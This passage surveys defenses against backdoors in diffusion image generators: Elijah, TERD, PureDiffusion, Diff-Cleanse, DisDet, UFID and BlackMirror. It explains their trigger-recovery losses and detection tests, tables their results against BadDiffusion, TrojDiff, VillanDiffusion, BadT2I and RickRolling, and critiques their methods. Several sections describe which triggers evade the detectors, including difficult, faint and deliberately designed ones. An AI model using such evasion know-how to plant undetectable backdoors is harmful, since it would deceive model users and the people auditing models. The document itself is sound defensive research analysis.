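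Elijah thus uses the right λ for some models and a wrong one for others, yet An and colleagues report almost perfect detection on all of them, possibly because the search doesn't have to find the real trigger. They noticed that the recovered pattern usually differs from the attacker's but can still set off the backdoor. A network trained to respond to one white square apparently responds to a range of similar patterns, and a defender needs to find only one of them. An inexact λ therefore matters less, but the search may still fail to find a working pattern when λ is far off.

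### Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

With a candidate trigger in hand, the defender adds it to fresh noise and runs the full sampler. An and colleagues found 16 images per model sufficient. If the candidate sets off a backdoor with a fixed target, all 16 should show the same thing. The uniformity score measures this as the average distance between pairs of images:

S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

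The score compares 16 images only with one another, in 120 pairs, so it requires no knowledge of the target. A lower uniformity score means more uniform images, and 16 identical images would score zero. The score assumes that triggered images look alike, which Mo and colleagues dispute because TrojDiff can produce varied targets.

Elijah also computes the images' total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, which is higher for noisy images than for smooth ones. An and colleagues expected the attacker's target to be a proper picture. A clean model, in contrast, usually produces poor images unlike its training data when given the recovered pattern, because it has never seen noise with a shifted mean. Low values on both measures therefore suggest a backdoor.

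Generating the images takes about as much computation as finding the trigger. For a small DDPM, finding the trigger takes 100 updates with 100 noise samples each, which is 10,000 runs of the network plus the gradient calculations. Generating 16 images at 1,000 timesteps each takes 16,000 runs.

The defender then has to decide how low the two scores must be to flag a model as backdoored. An and colleagues tried two ways of deciding. In one, the defender has some clean models and some models backdoored by a known attack, and uses their scores to train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many simple decision trees. An and colleagues chose it because it can handle scores on very different scales. They always tested it on an attack missing from its training set, to see whether it could recognize unfamiliar attacks.

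In the other version, the defender has only clean models. They run Elijah on each one and set a threshold that 5 percent of the clean models score below. Any new model that scores below the threshold counts as backdoored. This version uses either the uniformity score or the total variation, not both.

Elijah needs no real images, but it does need a collection of other models that the defender trusts. This is easy to assemble for small models trained on standard datasets. It would be harder for a large commercial generator, which may have few comparable models, none of them certified clean. The threshold is set so that about 50 of every 1,000 clean models would trigger a false alarm, and on a sharing site these false alarms could easily outnumber the real backdoors.

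### Detection results

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering 13 samplers and all three noise attacks. They downloaded clean models from Hugging Face or trained their own, and got the backdoored ones from the attacks' creators or made them with the official code. The models included DDPMs, latent diffusion models and noise conditional score networks (NCSN), a related type that keeps the image at full strength while adding increasing amounts of noise. Most were trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA-HQ's celebrity faces.

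| Attack | Models | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | Total variation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.2% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100% | 96.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
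| VillanDiffusion | Deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

With the random forest, detection accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent in every group, and it was 100 percent for each of the 11 deterministic samplers. The lowest accuracy, 92.0 percent, came from the uniformity threshold on BadDiffusion, even though λ = 0.5 is almost exactly right for that attack. Choosing λ well evidently does not by itself determine how accurate the final classification is.

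An and colleagues also tested Elijah on TrojDiff backdoors with white squares from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels and on BadDiffusion backdoors with 5 to 90 percent of the training data corrupted. Elijah detected all of them, as well as a backdoored model used for inpainting. Elijah uses the recovered trigger to repair the models it flags.

These are strong results for a first defense, and leaving the tested attack out of the random forest's training set made the test harder. But all three attacks plant a backdoor by shifting the noise, so success on an unseen one is weak evidence that Elijah would work against a different kind of attack. An and colleagues also chose λ by its detection results on a subset of models, which may have favored the attacks they later tested. Two groups presenting rival defenses, Mo and colleagues and the PureDiffusion researchers, later reran Elijah on their own models and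 measured much lower accuracy.

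## How TERD and its successors recover a trigger without knowing the attack's formula

Elijah needs a value for λ, the multiple of the trigger in the network's output, and the right value differs from attack to attack. TERD (Trigger Estimation and Refinement for Diffusion), the defense by Mo and colleagues, doesn't need λ. It runs the network on two noise samples that contain the same candidate trigger and subtracts one of the network's errors from the other. Both errors should contain the same multiple of the trigger, so the subtraction cancels it whatever the value of λ.

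### Canceling the unknown term

On a triggered input, a perfectly trained backdoored network returns

ε_θ(x_t, t) = ε + d(t)·r

where ε is the noise in the input, r is the trigger and d(t) is the multiple set by the attack's training objective. At timestep T, this is the λ that Elijah has to guess, about 0.5 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff.

The defender draws two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, and mixes the same candidate trigger τ into both. They run the network on each mixture and subtract the noise it should have predicted:

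e₁ = ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁

e₂ = ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂

If τ is the real trigger, both errors equal d(t)·r, so their difference is zero. Mo and colleagues get to the same result through the triangle inequality:

½‖e₁ − d(t)·r‖ + ½‖e₂ − d(t)·r‖ ≥ ½‖e₁ − e₂‖

The left side is the attacker's own training loss, averaged over two noise samples. The defender cannot calculate it without knowing d(t), but the attacker has already trained the network to make it small. The defender can calculate the right side, which is never larger than the left and so must also be small.

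Suppose the real trigger raises one pixel by 1, and the two samples have noise of 0.3 and −1.1 at that pixel. A BadDiffusion network outputs 0.8 and −0.6, so both errors are 0.5. A TrojDiff network outputs 0.3 and −1.1, so both errors are 0. For each network, the difference between the two errors is zero.

A small difference does not prove that τ is a trigger, however. With no trigger at all, a well-trained network predicts both noise samples accurately, both errors are close to zero, and so is their difference. Elijah's loss has the same weakness, but TERD adds a term that rewards larger patterns:

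Loss(τ) = ‖e₁ − e₂‖ − w·‖τ‖

The weight w is tiny, 0.00005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 for larger images, so the reward can enlarge the pattern only where this hardly increases the difference between the errors, as should happen with the real trigger. Mo and colleagues expect the search to end with a pattern near zero on a clean model. They do not prove this, but in their tests the patterns recovered from clean and backdoored models were easy to tell apart.

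### Standing in for the attacker's target

The defender still cannot build x_t exactly, because the mixing formula contains the target and the attacker's coefficient c(t). TERD handles this in two stages, trigger estimation and trigger refinement.

Estimation uses only the noisiest 1 percent of timesteps, from about 990 to 1,000. At these timesteps, the standard schedule reduces the target to less than 1 percent of its original strength, and c(t) is almost exactly 1. TERD can therefore replace the target with random noise and set c(t) to 1. Mo and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions of the noised target and its noised replacement never increases with t, so the substitution causes the least error near timestep T. This stage takes 3,000 updates.

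To refine the rough trigger, TERD feeds it into a 10-step DDIM sampler, which generates an estimate of the target. This estimate replaces the random stand-in near timestep T. It also lets TERD use the first 1 percent of timesteps, where the noisy image is almost the target. TERD then runs another 1,000 updates using the average of the two-noise loss at both ends of the process, tracing each change in the trigger through the ten sampling steps.

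Mo and colleagues tested each stage separately. With estimation alone, TERD caught 89 percent of backdoored models but wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean ones. With refinement alone, it wrongly flagged no clean models but caught only 78 percent of the backdoored ones. With both stages, it classified every model correctly. Refinement is hard to optimize from a random starting point, and estimation provides a better one.

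### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

Mo and colleagues dispute Elijah's assumption that images generated with a trigger look alike. They also argue that an imperfectly recovered trigger may not produce the target at all. TERD therefore examines the recovered trigger instead of the images it produces.

The pattern describes a shifted noise distribution, with mean τ instead of zero. For each pixel, TERD calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the shifted distribution and clean noise. When both have a variance of 1, the divergence at pixel i is τ_i²/2. TERD then computes the mean M and variance V of these values across all pixels.

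A 32×32 single-channel image has 1,024 pixels, and a 14×14 patch of strength 1 covers 196 of them. The divergence is 0.5 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so M is 0.5 × 196/1,024, or about 0.096. V is 0.5² × 0.191 × 0.809, or about 0.039, where 0.191 is the share of pixels inside the patch and 0.809 is the share outside. A trigger that covers the whole image at strength 0.5 has a divergence of 0.125 at every pixel, so M is 0.125 but V is 0, and a test that used only V would miss the trigger.

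M alone can fail to distinguish a small patch from the noise that the search leaves on a clean model. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, its M would be slightly higher than that of a 4×4 patch of strength 1, but the patch's V would be about 20 times as high.

| Recovered pattern | M | V |
|---|---|---|
| 14×14 patch, strength 1 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Whole image, strength 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
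| 4×4 patch, strength 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0038 |
| Faint random values from a clean model | 0.0098 | 0.0002 |

TrojDiff also weakens the noise by the factor γ, so TERD estimates γ along with the trigger and includes it in the divergence. The Hello Kitty trigger uses a γ of 0.6, and the weaker noise alone adds about 0.19 to the divergence of each affected pixel, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

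Mo and colleagues tried two ways of using M and V to decide whether a model is backdoored. The first is a one-layer network trained on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all with the same BadDiffusion trigger and target. The second needs only clean models. They measured M and V on 100 of them and flagged any new model whose M or V was more than three standard deviations above the clean average. If the scores were normally distributed, this would wrongly flag at most about one clean model in 370, compared with one in 20 for Elijah's thresholds. A test on 100 clean models is too small to confirm such a low rate.

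### Checking a single noise sample

A recovered trigger also lets a defender screen noise samples, so a service could keep using a backdoored model and refuse triggered noise. TERD calculates how likely each sample is under clean noise and under noise with mean τ, and rejects the sample if the second likelihood is higher.

When both distributions have a variance of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

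Σ τ_i·x_i − ½ Σ τ_i²

where x_i is the sample's value at pixel i. A positive result means that the sample probably contains the trigger. For the 14×14 patch of strength 1, the second sum is 196. Clean noise gives results with a mean of −98 and a standard deviation of 14, which is the square root of 196. Triggered noise has a mean of +98 and the same standard deviation. The cutoff at zero is seven standard deviations from both means, so a mistake would happen about once in a trillion samples.

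The test can work even with a poorly recovered trigger. If the search finds only half of the patch's pixels and leaves the rest blank, the means become −49 and +49 and the standard deviation about 10, so the two groups still hardly overlap. Triggered noise gets a positive score on average as long as the distance between the recovered trigger and the real one is less than the real trigger's norm. A faint trigger has a small norm, so the recovered trigger has to be closer to the real one. Mo and colleagues found that detection got worse when they weakened the trigger enough.

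### How well TERD worked

Mo and colleagues tested TERD on CIFAR-10 with six combinations of triggers and targets for each of the three noise attacks. They used 100 clean models, 20 backdoored models per combination and 50,000 noise samples, and TERD classified every model and sample correctly. TrojDiff's targets included horses and handwritten sevens, which differ from image to image, so judging the pattern instead of the pictures seems to have worked as intended.

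The recovered triggers were less impressive. Their average distance from the real triggers was 4.3 for TrojDiff, 20.7 for BadDiffusion and 30.0 for VillanDiffusion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 30 means a typical error of about 0.54 per value on a scale from −1 to 1. All three distances were still smaller than Elijah's in the same tests.

TERD also made no mistakes on the larger face images of CelebA and CelebA-HQ, using a detector and thresholds from CIFAR-10 models. It thus avoids a practical obstacle that Elijah faces because it needs comparable models for reference. Detection remained perfect with trigger patches from 4×4 to 14×14 pixels and with 2 to 20 percent of the training data corrupted. Finding a trigger took 11 to 25 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, less than 1 percent of the model's training time. Checking a noise sample then took less than 0.003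 seconds.

TERD's perfect scores in every test suggest that the tests were fairly easy. They used the triggers published with the attacks, and all these triggers fit the common formula from which TERD derives its loss. PureDiffusion tests more difficult triggers.

### PureDiffusion follows the trigger over many steps

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) describes a first version of the defense, tested only on BadDiffusion. It keeps Elijah's idea of looking for the trigger in the network's output but applies it to the first ten denoising steps instead of one. A pattern that satisfies the condition at timestep T by accident is less likely to keep satisfying it as the sampler continues.

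*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* extends this to the first 50 steps and adds a second loss. The search starts from noise plus the candidate trigger τ, runs the sampler for a random number of steps up to 50, and compares the network's output with the amount of trigger it should contain at that point. This is the multi-timestep distribution-shift loss:

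L_MDS = E‖ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε), t) − λ_t·τ‖²

The comparison requires a value of λ_t for each step. A defender can take it from the formula for a particular attack, but then has to guess which attack planted the backdoor. The alternative is to plant a second backdoor in a copy of the model, with a trigger the defender knows, and measure how much of it appears in the output at each step:

λ_t = (output · known trigger) / ‖known trigger‖²

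The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two arrays value by value and adding up the results. These measurements should also apply to the unknown trigger, since λ_t does not depend on the trigger's shape. They still depend on the attack the defender used to plant the second backdoor, so this method does not fully avoid guessing the attack's formula. The paper also recommends the measurement for defenders without access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a search that uses gradients through the network.

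The second loss, denoising consistency, avoids λ_t. When the noise contains the trigger, a backdoored model moves toward the same target from any starting point. The loss therefore runs the sampler from two noise samples with the same candidate trigger, subtracts the known noise from each output, and penalizes any difference between the results. This is essentially TERD's two-noise comparison. The main difference is that TERD builds x_t from a stand-in for the target, while PureDiffusion generates it with the suspect model.

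PureDiffusion applies the shift loss first and the consistency loss second because they have different strengths. In one comparison, triggers found with the shift loss alone produced the target 93 percent of the time but were at a distance of 29.8 from the real triggers. Triggers found with the consistency loss alone were closer, at 19.3, but worked only 73 percent of the time. Using both in sequence produced triggers that worked 93 percent of the time and were at a distance of 18.3. With 50 steps, the search took about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics processor.

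Distance from the attacker's pattern is a poor measure of how useful a recovered trigger is. For the first version, Truong and Le compared recovered triggers with the real ones on ten pairs of triggers and targets, and in seven of them the recovered trigger produced the target at least as often. For one warning-sign trigger, the real pattern worked 62.5 percent of the time and the recovered one every time, although the distance between the two was 31.7. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images, but the general result fits what An and colleagues saw with Elijah.

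### Results on harder triggers

PureDiffusion's detector combines Elijah's approach with TERD's and flags a model if either of two tests is positive. The first test compares images generated with and without the recovered trigger, and is positive if the images without it are, on average, at least five times as far apart as those with it. This test requires no trusted models because it compares the model only with itself. The second test calculates the KL divergence of the recovered trigger, as TERD does, and compares it with a threshold derived from clean models.

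The researchers tested all three defenses on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mainly on CIFAR-10. Some backdoors used the attacks' standard triggers, such as a white or grey box. Others used triggers the researchers chose because they were hard to recover, such as warning signs and an 18×18 stop sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each defense caught.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
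|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Standard | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | Standard | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Standard | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

PureDiffusion's detection results reach 100 percent only on the standard triggers, although the text of *A Dual-Purpose Framework* claims that figure in all cases. On the difficult triggers, it missed almost a quarter of the VillanDiffusion models and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the clean models in the same test. It still did far better than TERD, which missed nearly all of those VillanDiffusion models. But the researchers chose the difficult triggers themselves and ran the rival defenses with their original settings, which may partly explain the size of the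 gap.

Nobody has explained why some triggers are harder to recover than others; Truong and Le only remark that some are harder "for some reasons". When the trigger was a picture of a house, the triggers recovered by Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all produced the target more than 90 percent of the time on standard diffusion models. With the large stop sign on the same type of model, Elijah's and TERD's triggers never produced the target, and PureDiffusion's did so 69 percent of the time. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because TERD also failed on the smaller 14×14 stop sign.

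Corrupting less of the training data also made triggers harder to recover. In tests with 10 to 50 percent corrupted data, all three methods did worse at the lower rates, and at 10 percent the patterns from Elijah and TERD rarely produced the target. These results may be consistent with those of Mo and colleagues, who reported perfect detection down to 2 percent. They counted how many models TERD flagged, and a pattern that fails to produce the target may still be large enough to push M or V over the threshold.

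Combining the two tests helps because they fail in different situations. Among models with three different targets, the image comparison detected 52 percent and the KL test 97 percent. Among models whose triggers were limited in strength to resemble ordinary noise, the KL test detected 24 percent and the image comparison 97 percent. Together, the tests detected 98 percent of the models with three targets and 97 percent of those with weaker triggers.

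The reported false alarm rates are inconsistent. A detector that flags a model when either test does cannot pass more clean models than each test passes alone. On the models with several targets, the image comparison passed 93.2 percent of clean models, but the paper reports 98.9 percent for the combined detector. The figures for faint triggers have the same problem. Either the rows come from different runs or the researchers combined the tests in some other way, so the low rate of false alarms is doubtful.

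*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) later reran the defenses on VillanDiffusion. Elijah detected 14.8 percent of the models, TERD 86.2 percent and PureDiffusion all of them. None of the three detected any models with newer, nearly invisible triggers, so PureDiffusion's 97 percent on faint triggers does not carry over to every trigger that resembles ordinary noise.

### Diff-Cleanse searches for a loss of variety

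Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all search for a trigger using the network's outputs during denoising, while *Diff-Cleanse* uses only the finished images. It searches for a pattern that makes a model generate similar images from different noise, on the theory that an attacker wants the trigger to produce the target reliably. This requires neither λ nor TERD's two-noise comparison.

Diff-Cleanse adds a candidate trigger to a batch of noise samples, 100 for CIFAR-10, and runs the whole sampler. CLIP's image encoder turns each finished image into a vector. The similarity loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so it falls as the images become more alike. Diff-Cleanse updates the trigger using the linear relation between trigger and image in the attacks' mixing formula, instead of tracing the trigger's effect through every sampling step. Diff-Cleanse calls this black-box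 trigger inversion, although it assumes that the defender has the model's weights, which the later repair requires.

Similarity alone is misleading because clean models also have patterns that make their images alike. These patterns, called natural triggers, usually lead to plain colors or random noise. A second loss therefore penalizes images whose entropy, a measure of how much their pixel values vary, is above 8.5 or below 0.1. Adding this loss raised detection accuracy from 65 to 100 percent for BadDiffusion, from 51 to 97 percent for VillanDiffusion, and from 75 to 100 percent for TrojDiff. The loss is based on the assumption that the attacker wants a recognizable picture, so it would steer the search away from a plain black target.

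After each update, Diff-Cleanse measures the share of images in the largest group of similar ones. It flags the model as soon as this share exceeds one half, and passes it if the share has not done so after 100 updates. The defender needs no real images and no other models for comparison. The search took 2 to 9 minutes on a V100 graphics processor, and was slowest for BadDiffusion because it used the 1,000-step DDPM sampler.

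The researchers tested the method on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Accuracy was 100 percent in every group except VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10, where it was 97 percent. The recovered triggers also usually produced the attacker's target. They did so 90 percent of the time for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and every time on CelebA-HQ, and 71 and 73 percent of the time for the TrojDiff attacks whose target was a class of images. A defender can look at the resulting pictures and see what the attacker planted, which is more convincing evidence of a backdoor than a high divergence score.

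These tests gave the defender some information that a real one would lack. The main text gives a cosine similarity of 0.9 as the threshold for counting two images as similar in all experiments, but the appendix gives 0.75 for attacks that target a class of images. The researchers also matched the sampler to the attack, using DDPM for BadDiffusion and DDIM for the others. A defender who does not know which attack to expect would have to try several combinations of threshold and sampler, and each extra attempt gives a clean model another chance to fail the test. The researchers do not report how often that would happen.

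## Detecting triggered requests from inputs and outputs alone

Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse all need access to the model's weights. A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model has only black-box access, but it can still screen each request. DisDet checks whether the starting noise looks normal. UFID checks whether slightly different versions of a request give suspiciously similar images, and BlackMirror checks whether the image departs from the prompt in a recurring way.

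### DisDet checks whether the noise still looks Gaussian

TERD can screen single noise samples, but only after it has recovered a trigger from the model's weights. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, proposed a test that requires neither the trigger nor the model. It sorts all the values in a noise sample into a histogram with 50 bins and compares this with a histogram of clean noise, using the KL divergence:

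D = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the share of the sample's values that fall into bin k, and q_k is the share for clean noise. The score is zero if the two histograms are identical.

Clean noise rarely scores exactly zero, because a limited number of random values seldom fills the bins in perfect proportion. Sui and colleagues therefore scored clean samples and set the threshold three standard deviations above the average score. For CIFAR-10, this is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012, or 0.067. Their CelebA images have four times as many values, so the histograms are smoother and the threshold is only 0.016.

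| Noise sample | Average score, CIFAR-10 | Average score, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| With TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| With BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger | 0.269 | 0.260 |

DisDet caught all the triggered samples and passed 99.8 percent of the clean ones. It takes almost no compute to run, since it only counts values.

The Hello Kitty picture may contribute little to the TrojDiff result, since TrojDiff's weakened noise alone gives a divergence of about 0.19, close to the measured 0.183. But BadDiffusion keeps the noise at full strength and had an even higher divergence, so shifting the values can also make a trigger detectable.

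A histogram ignores where each value lies in the image, which makes small triggers hard to detect. A 3×3 white square covers less than 1 percent of a CIFAR-10 image and would hardly change the histogram. Sui and colleagues left out patch triggers, partly because a person could see them more easily, but nobody inspects the input noise in an automated service. They also designed a trigger that passes their test. Like Elijah, DisDet cannot detect text triggers.

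### UFID changes the request and compares the images

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, examine the images instead of the noise, so their method covers both noise and text triggers. They reason that a clean image depends on the whole input and should change when the input does, while a triggered image depends mainly on the trigger and should stay much the same as long as the trigger remains.

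UFID makes four variants of each request. If the input is noise, UFID adds fresh Gaussian noise at 1 percent strength to each copy. If the input is a prompt, it appends a random phrase to each copy, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model then generates five images, one from the original request and one from each variant. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors, and UFID computes a score from the cosine similarities of the ten pairs. If the score is above a threshold, the service rejects the request. Otherwise, it returns the image made from the original request.

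To set its threshold, UFID generates one image for each of 20 clean requests, calculates each image's average similarity to the other 19, and takes the highest average. This threshold could cause false alarms on ordinary prompts, because the five images in a test come from nearly identical requests and should resemble one another more than images from 20 different requests do, even without a trigger. The main tests of text triggers by Guan and colleagues may not have revealed this problem, because their prompts were captions of celebrity faces or Pokémon pictures, for which even different requests give similar images.

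They also offer a proof for noise triggers. Clean images vary with variance σ_c and triggered images with variance σ_b, and both follow a Gaussian distribution. The added noise raises the input's variance from 1 to ρ², which, according to their lemma, divides the variance of the generated images by ρ² in both cases. They assume that

σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ²

and dividing by ρ² gives

σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² ≥ 1

so clean images should still differ from one another more than triggered images do after the noise is added.

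UFID's proof assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones before noise is added, which a critic of the method would dispute. Adding noise does not help in the proof's model. If σ_c is 10, σ_b is 4 and ρ² is 2, the gap between the variances shrinks from 6 to 3. The proof also sets ρ² to 2, which means adding noise at full strength, while noise at 1 percent strength raises this variance only to 1.0001.

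Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers with the DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, and this may be the main reason the clean images differ. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so a 1 percent change in the starting noise might leave a clean image almost unchanged and cause a false alarm.

### How well UFID worked in its own tests

Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and text triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the face and Pokémon captions. The table gives the AUROC on both datasets.

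| Attack | What the trigger produces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | A fixed picture of a hat | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | A fixed picture of Mickey Mouse | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Varied images of one class from the training data | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| TrojDiff | Varied handwritten sevens | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| VillanDiffusion | A fixed picture of a cat | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| RickRolling, whole prompt | Drawings of a bird with blue eyes | 0.90 and 0.91 |
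| RickRolling, one attribute | Black-and-white photos | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| Personalization | A cat toy | 0.82 and 0.81 |

TERD scored 1.00 on all the noise triggers. UFID scored nearly as high without access to the weights, even when TrojDiff's target was a whole class of images. On CIFAR-10 that class was horses, and CLIP apparently represents different horses similarly enough for UFID to detect the triggered requests. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with a measure of structural similarity between the images themselves, the AUROC fell to 0.84 for the horse target but stayed at 1.00 for the Mickey Mouse target.

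The choice of encoder matters for text triggers too. On VillanDiffusion with the Pokémon captions, encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, reached only 0.64 to 0.68.

UFID requires the service to generate five images for every one it delivers. Guan and colleagues found that detection was stable with four or more variants. They considered the delay acceptable because a modern sampler needs only about 25 steps and the service can generate the images in one batch. The service still has to do the extra computation on every request, though nearly all requests will be harmless.

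### Whether triggered images must look alike

UFID, like Elijah's uniformity score, assumes that triggered images resemble one another, so Mo and colleagues' objection about TrojDiff's varied targets also applies to UFID. UFID's results on horses and sevens partly answer this objection, because targets with different pixels can still have similar content, which an encoder can measure.

UFID doesn't work for attacks that change only part of the picture. For example, BadT2I can make a triggered prompt for a motorbike produce a bicycle, while the street, the weather and the camera angle vary as they would across clean images. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID's scores for clean and triggered prompts overlap almost completely for such attacks.

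In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem for several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the average similarity UFID computed among images from clean prompts and among images from triggered ones.

| Attack | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| RickRolling, whole prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| RickRolling, black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
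| BadT2I, dog replaced by cat | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| BadT2I, added patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.748 | 0.764 |

The gap is large when the trigger takes over the whole image and nearly disappears when it changes one object, a patch or the style. The clean averages also differ between models, so it is hard to choose one threshold for all of them. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a later study of another detector, reports running UFID with 15 variants per prompt and a threshold of 0.776, based on 3,000 clean prompts. Two of the three clean averages in the table are above that threshold, although the tests used different prompts and model versions.

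For BadT2I, Guan and colleagues proposed also using CLIP to score how poorly the image matches the prompt. Adding this to the similarity score gave an AUROC of 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for objects and 0.86 for styles, with 100 prompts for each.

Li, Xu and colleagues are more skeptical of this kind of score. They found that CLIP's similarity between prompt and image fell only from 0.321 to 0.305 when BadT2I replaced a dog with a cat, and hardly changed when it added a patch. The prompt still describes most of the image, so one wrong object has little effect on the score. However, they report testing the score only by itself, not in the combination that Guan and colleagues proposed.

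### BlackMirror looks for a mismatch that keeps coming back

Li, Xu and colleagues agree that a backdoor must produce something consistent, but they look for it in individual parts of the image. Their detector, BlackMirror, first uses MirrorMatch to find differences between the prompt and the image, then uses MirrorVerify to check whether these differences persist.

Suppose a customer asks for a dog sleeping on a bed near a window, and the prompt also contains BadT2I's trigger, an invisible zero-width space. The model draws a cat on the bed. BlackMirror uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt: dog, bed and window. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the image five times. BlackMirror keeps only objects that appear in at least three of these lists, which removes many incidental background details. The language model also checks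 whether different names refer to the same thing.

BlackMirror then sorts the objects into three groups. The bed and the window are in both the prompt and the image, so they are safe. The cat is new because it is only in the image, and the dog is lost because it is only in the prompt. New and lost objects are suspicious, but a clean generator also adds and omits objects. In this example, it might add a tree outside the window.

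MirrorVerify separates these ordinary errors from a backdoor by removing some of the safe objects from the prompt and generating new images. One variant might ask only for a dog sleeping near a window. The invisible trigger is still there, so a backdoored model should keep drawing a cat, while the tree will probably disappear from some images. For each of five new images, BlackMirror asks the vision-language model whether it contains a cat, and converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a probability. The stability score of a new object is the average:

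s_new = (1/5) · Σ s_i

where s_i is the probability that image i contains the object. For a lost object, BlackMirror averages 1 − s_i, the probability that it is absent. The request's final score is the highest among all its suspicious objects, and BlackMirror flags the request if this is above 0.999.

That threshold is very strict. The five probabilities must add up to more than 4.995, so one image with a slightly lower probability from the vision-language model can clear the object of suspicion. On BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, a looser threshold of 0.5 did worse because it flagged half of the clean requests, though it caught every triggered one. A stricter threshold of 0.9999 caught only half of the triggered requests. Li, Xu and colleagues describe BlackMirror as avoiding hand-tuned thresholds, but they chose 0.999 after comparing results on the attacks they were testing.

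For patches, BlackMirror checks whether any part of the image looks pasted in and whether the prompt calls for a logo, watermark or similar insert. For styles, it has the vision-language model choose from six options, such as watercolor, sketch or pixel art, or answer "none". In both cases, it rechecks any mismatch on the new images. BlackMirror flags a request if the object, patch or style check is positive. All the style attacks in the tests used a listed style, so the results don't show whether BlackMirror would detect an unlisted one.

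### BlackMirror's results against UFID

The main tests covered eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The F1 score in the table combines the share of triggered requests that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100. The false alarm rate is the share of clean requests that the detector flags.

| Attack | F1, UFID | F1, BlackMirror | False alarms, UFID | False alarms, BlackMirror |
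|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 66.7 | 87.0 | 52.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 60.9 | 85.7 | 37.9% | 10.3% |
| Personalization, dog to cat | 63.0 | 97.8 | 51.9% | 0% |
| RickRolling, dog to cat | 94.6 | 98.0 | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 90.9 | 80.0 | 0% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I, patch | 68.9 | 90.6 | 60.0% | 16.0% |
| RickRolling, black-and-white | 62.5 | 90.9 | 68.4% | 20.0% |
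| BadT2I, black-and-white | 71.0 | 85.7 | 60.0% | 28.0% |
| Average | 72.3 | 89.5 | 48.8% | 15.1% |

BlackMirror did better than UFID on every attack except VillanDiffusion, whose identical pictures suit UFID. Its advantage was largest where the trigger changed only one object. Simpler uses of similar tools scored much lower, with an average F1 of 69.3 for asking the vision-language model directly and 71.1 for comparing CLIP scores for separate regions of the image.

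Much of the improvement comes from MirrorVerify, which checks whether a mismatch persists. Without it, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93 percent of clean requests on average, and all of them for seven of the eight attacks, evidently because almost every generated image departs from its prompt in some way.

UFID might have done better with a different threshold. On RickRolling's dog-to-cat attack, it caught every triggered request but also flagged 60 percent of the clean ones, even though the average similarities were far apart, at 0.80 for clean requests and 0.93 for triggered ones. A higher threshold would probably have removed many of those false alarms. An AUROC comparison would not depend on the choice of threshold, but Li, Xu and colleagues report results only at fixed thresholds.

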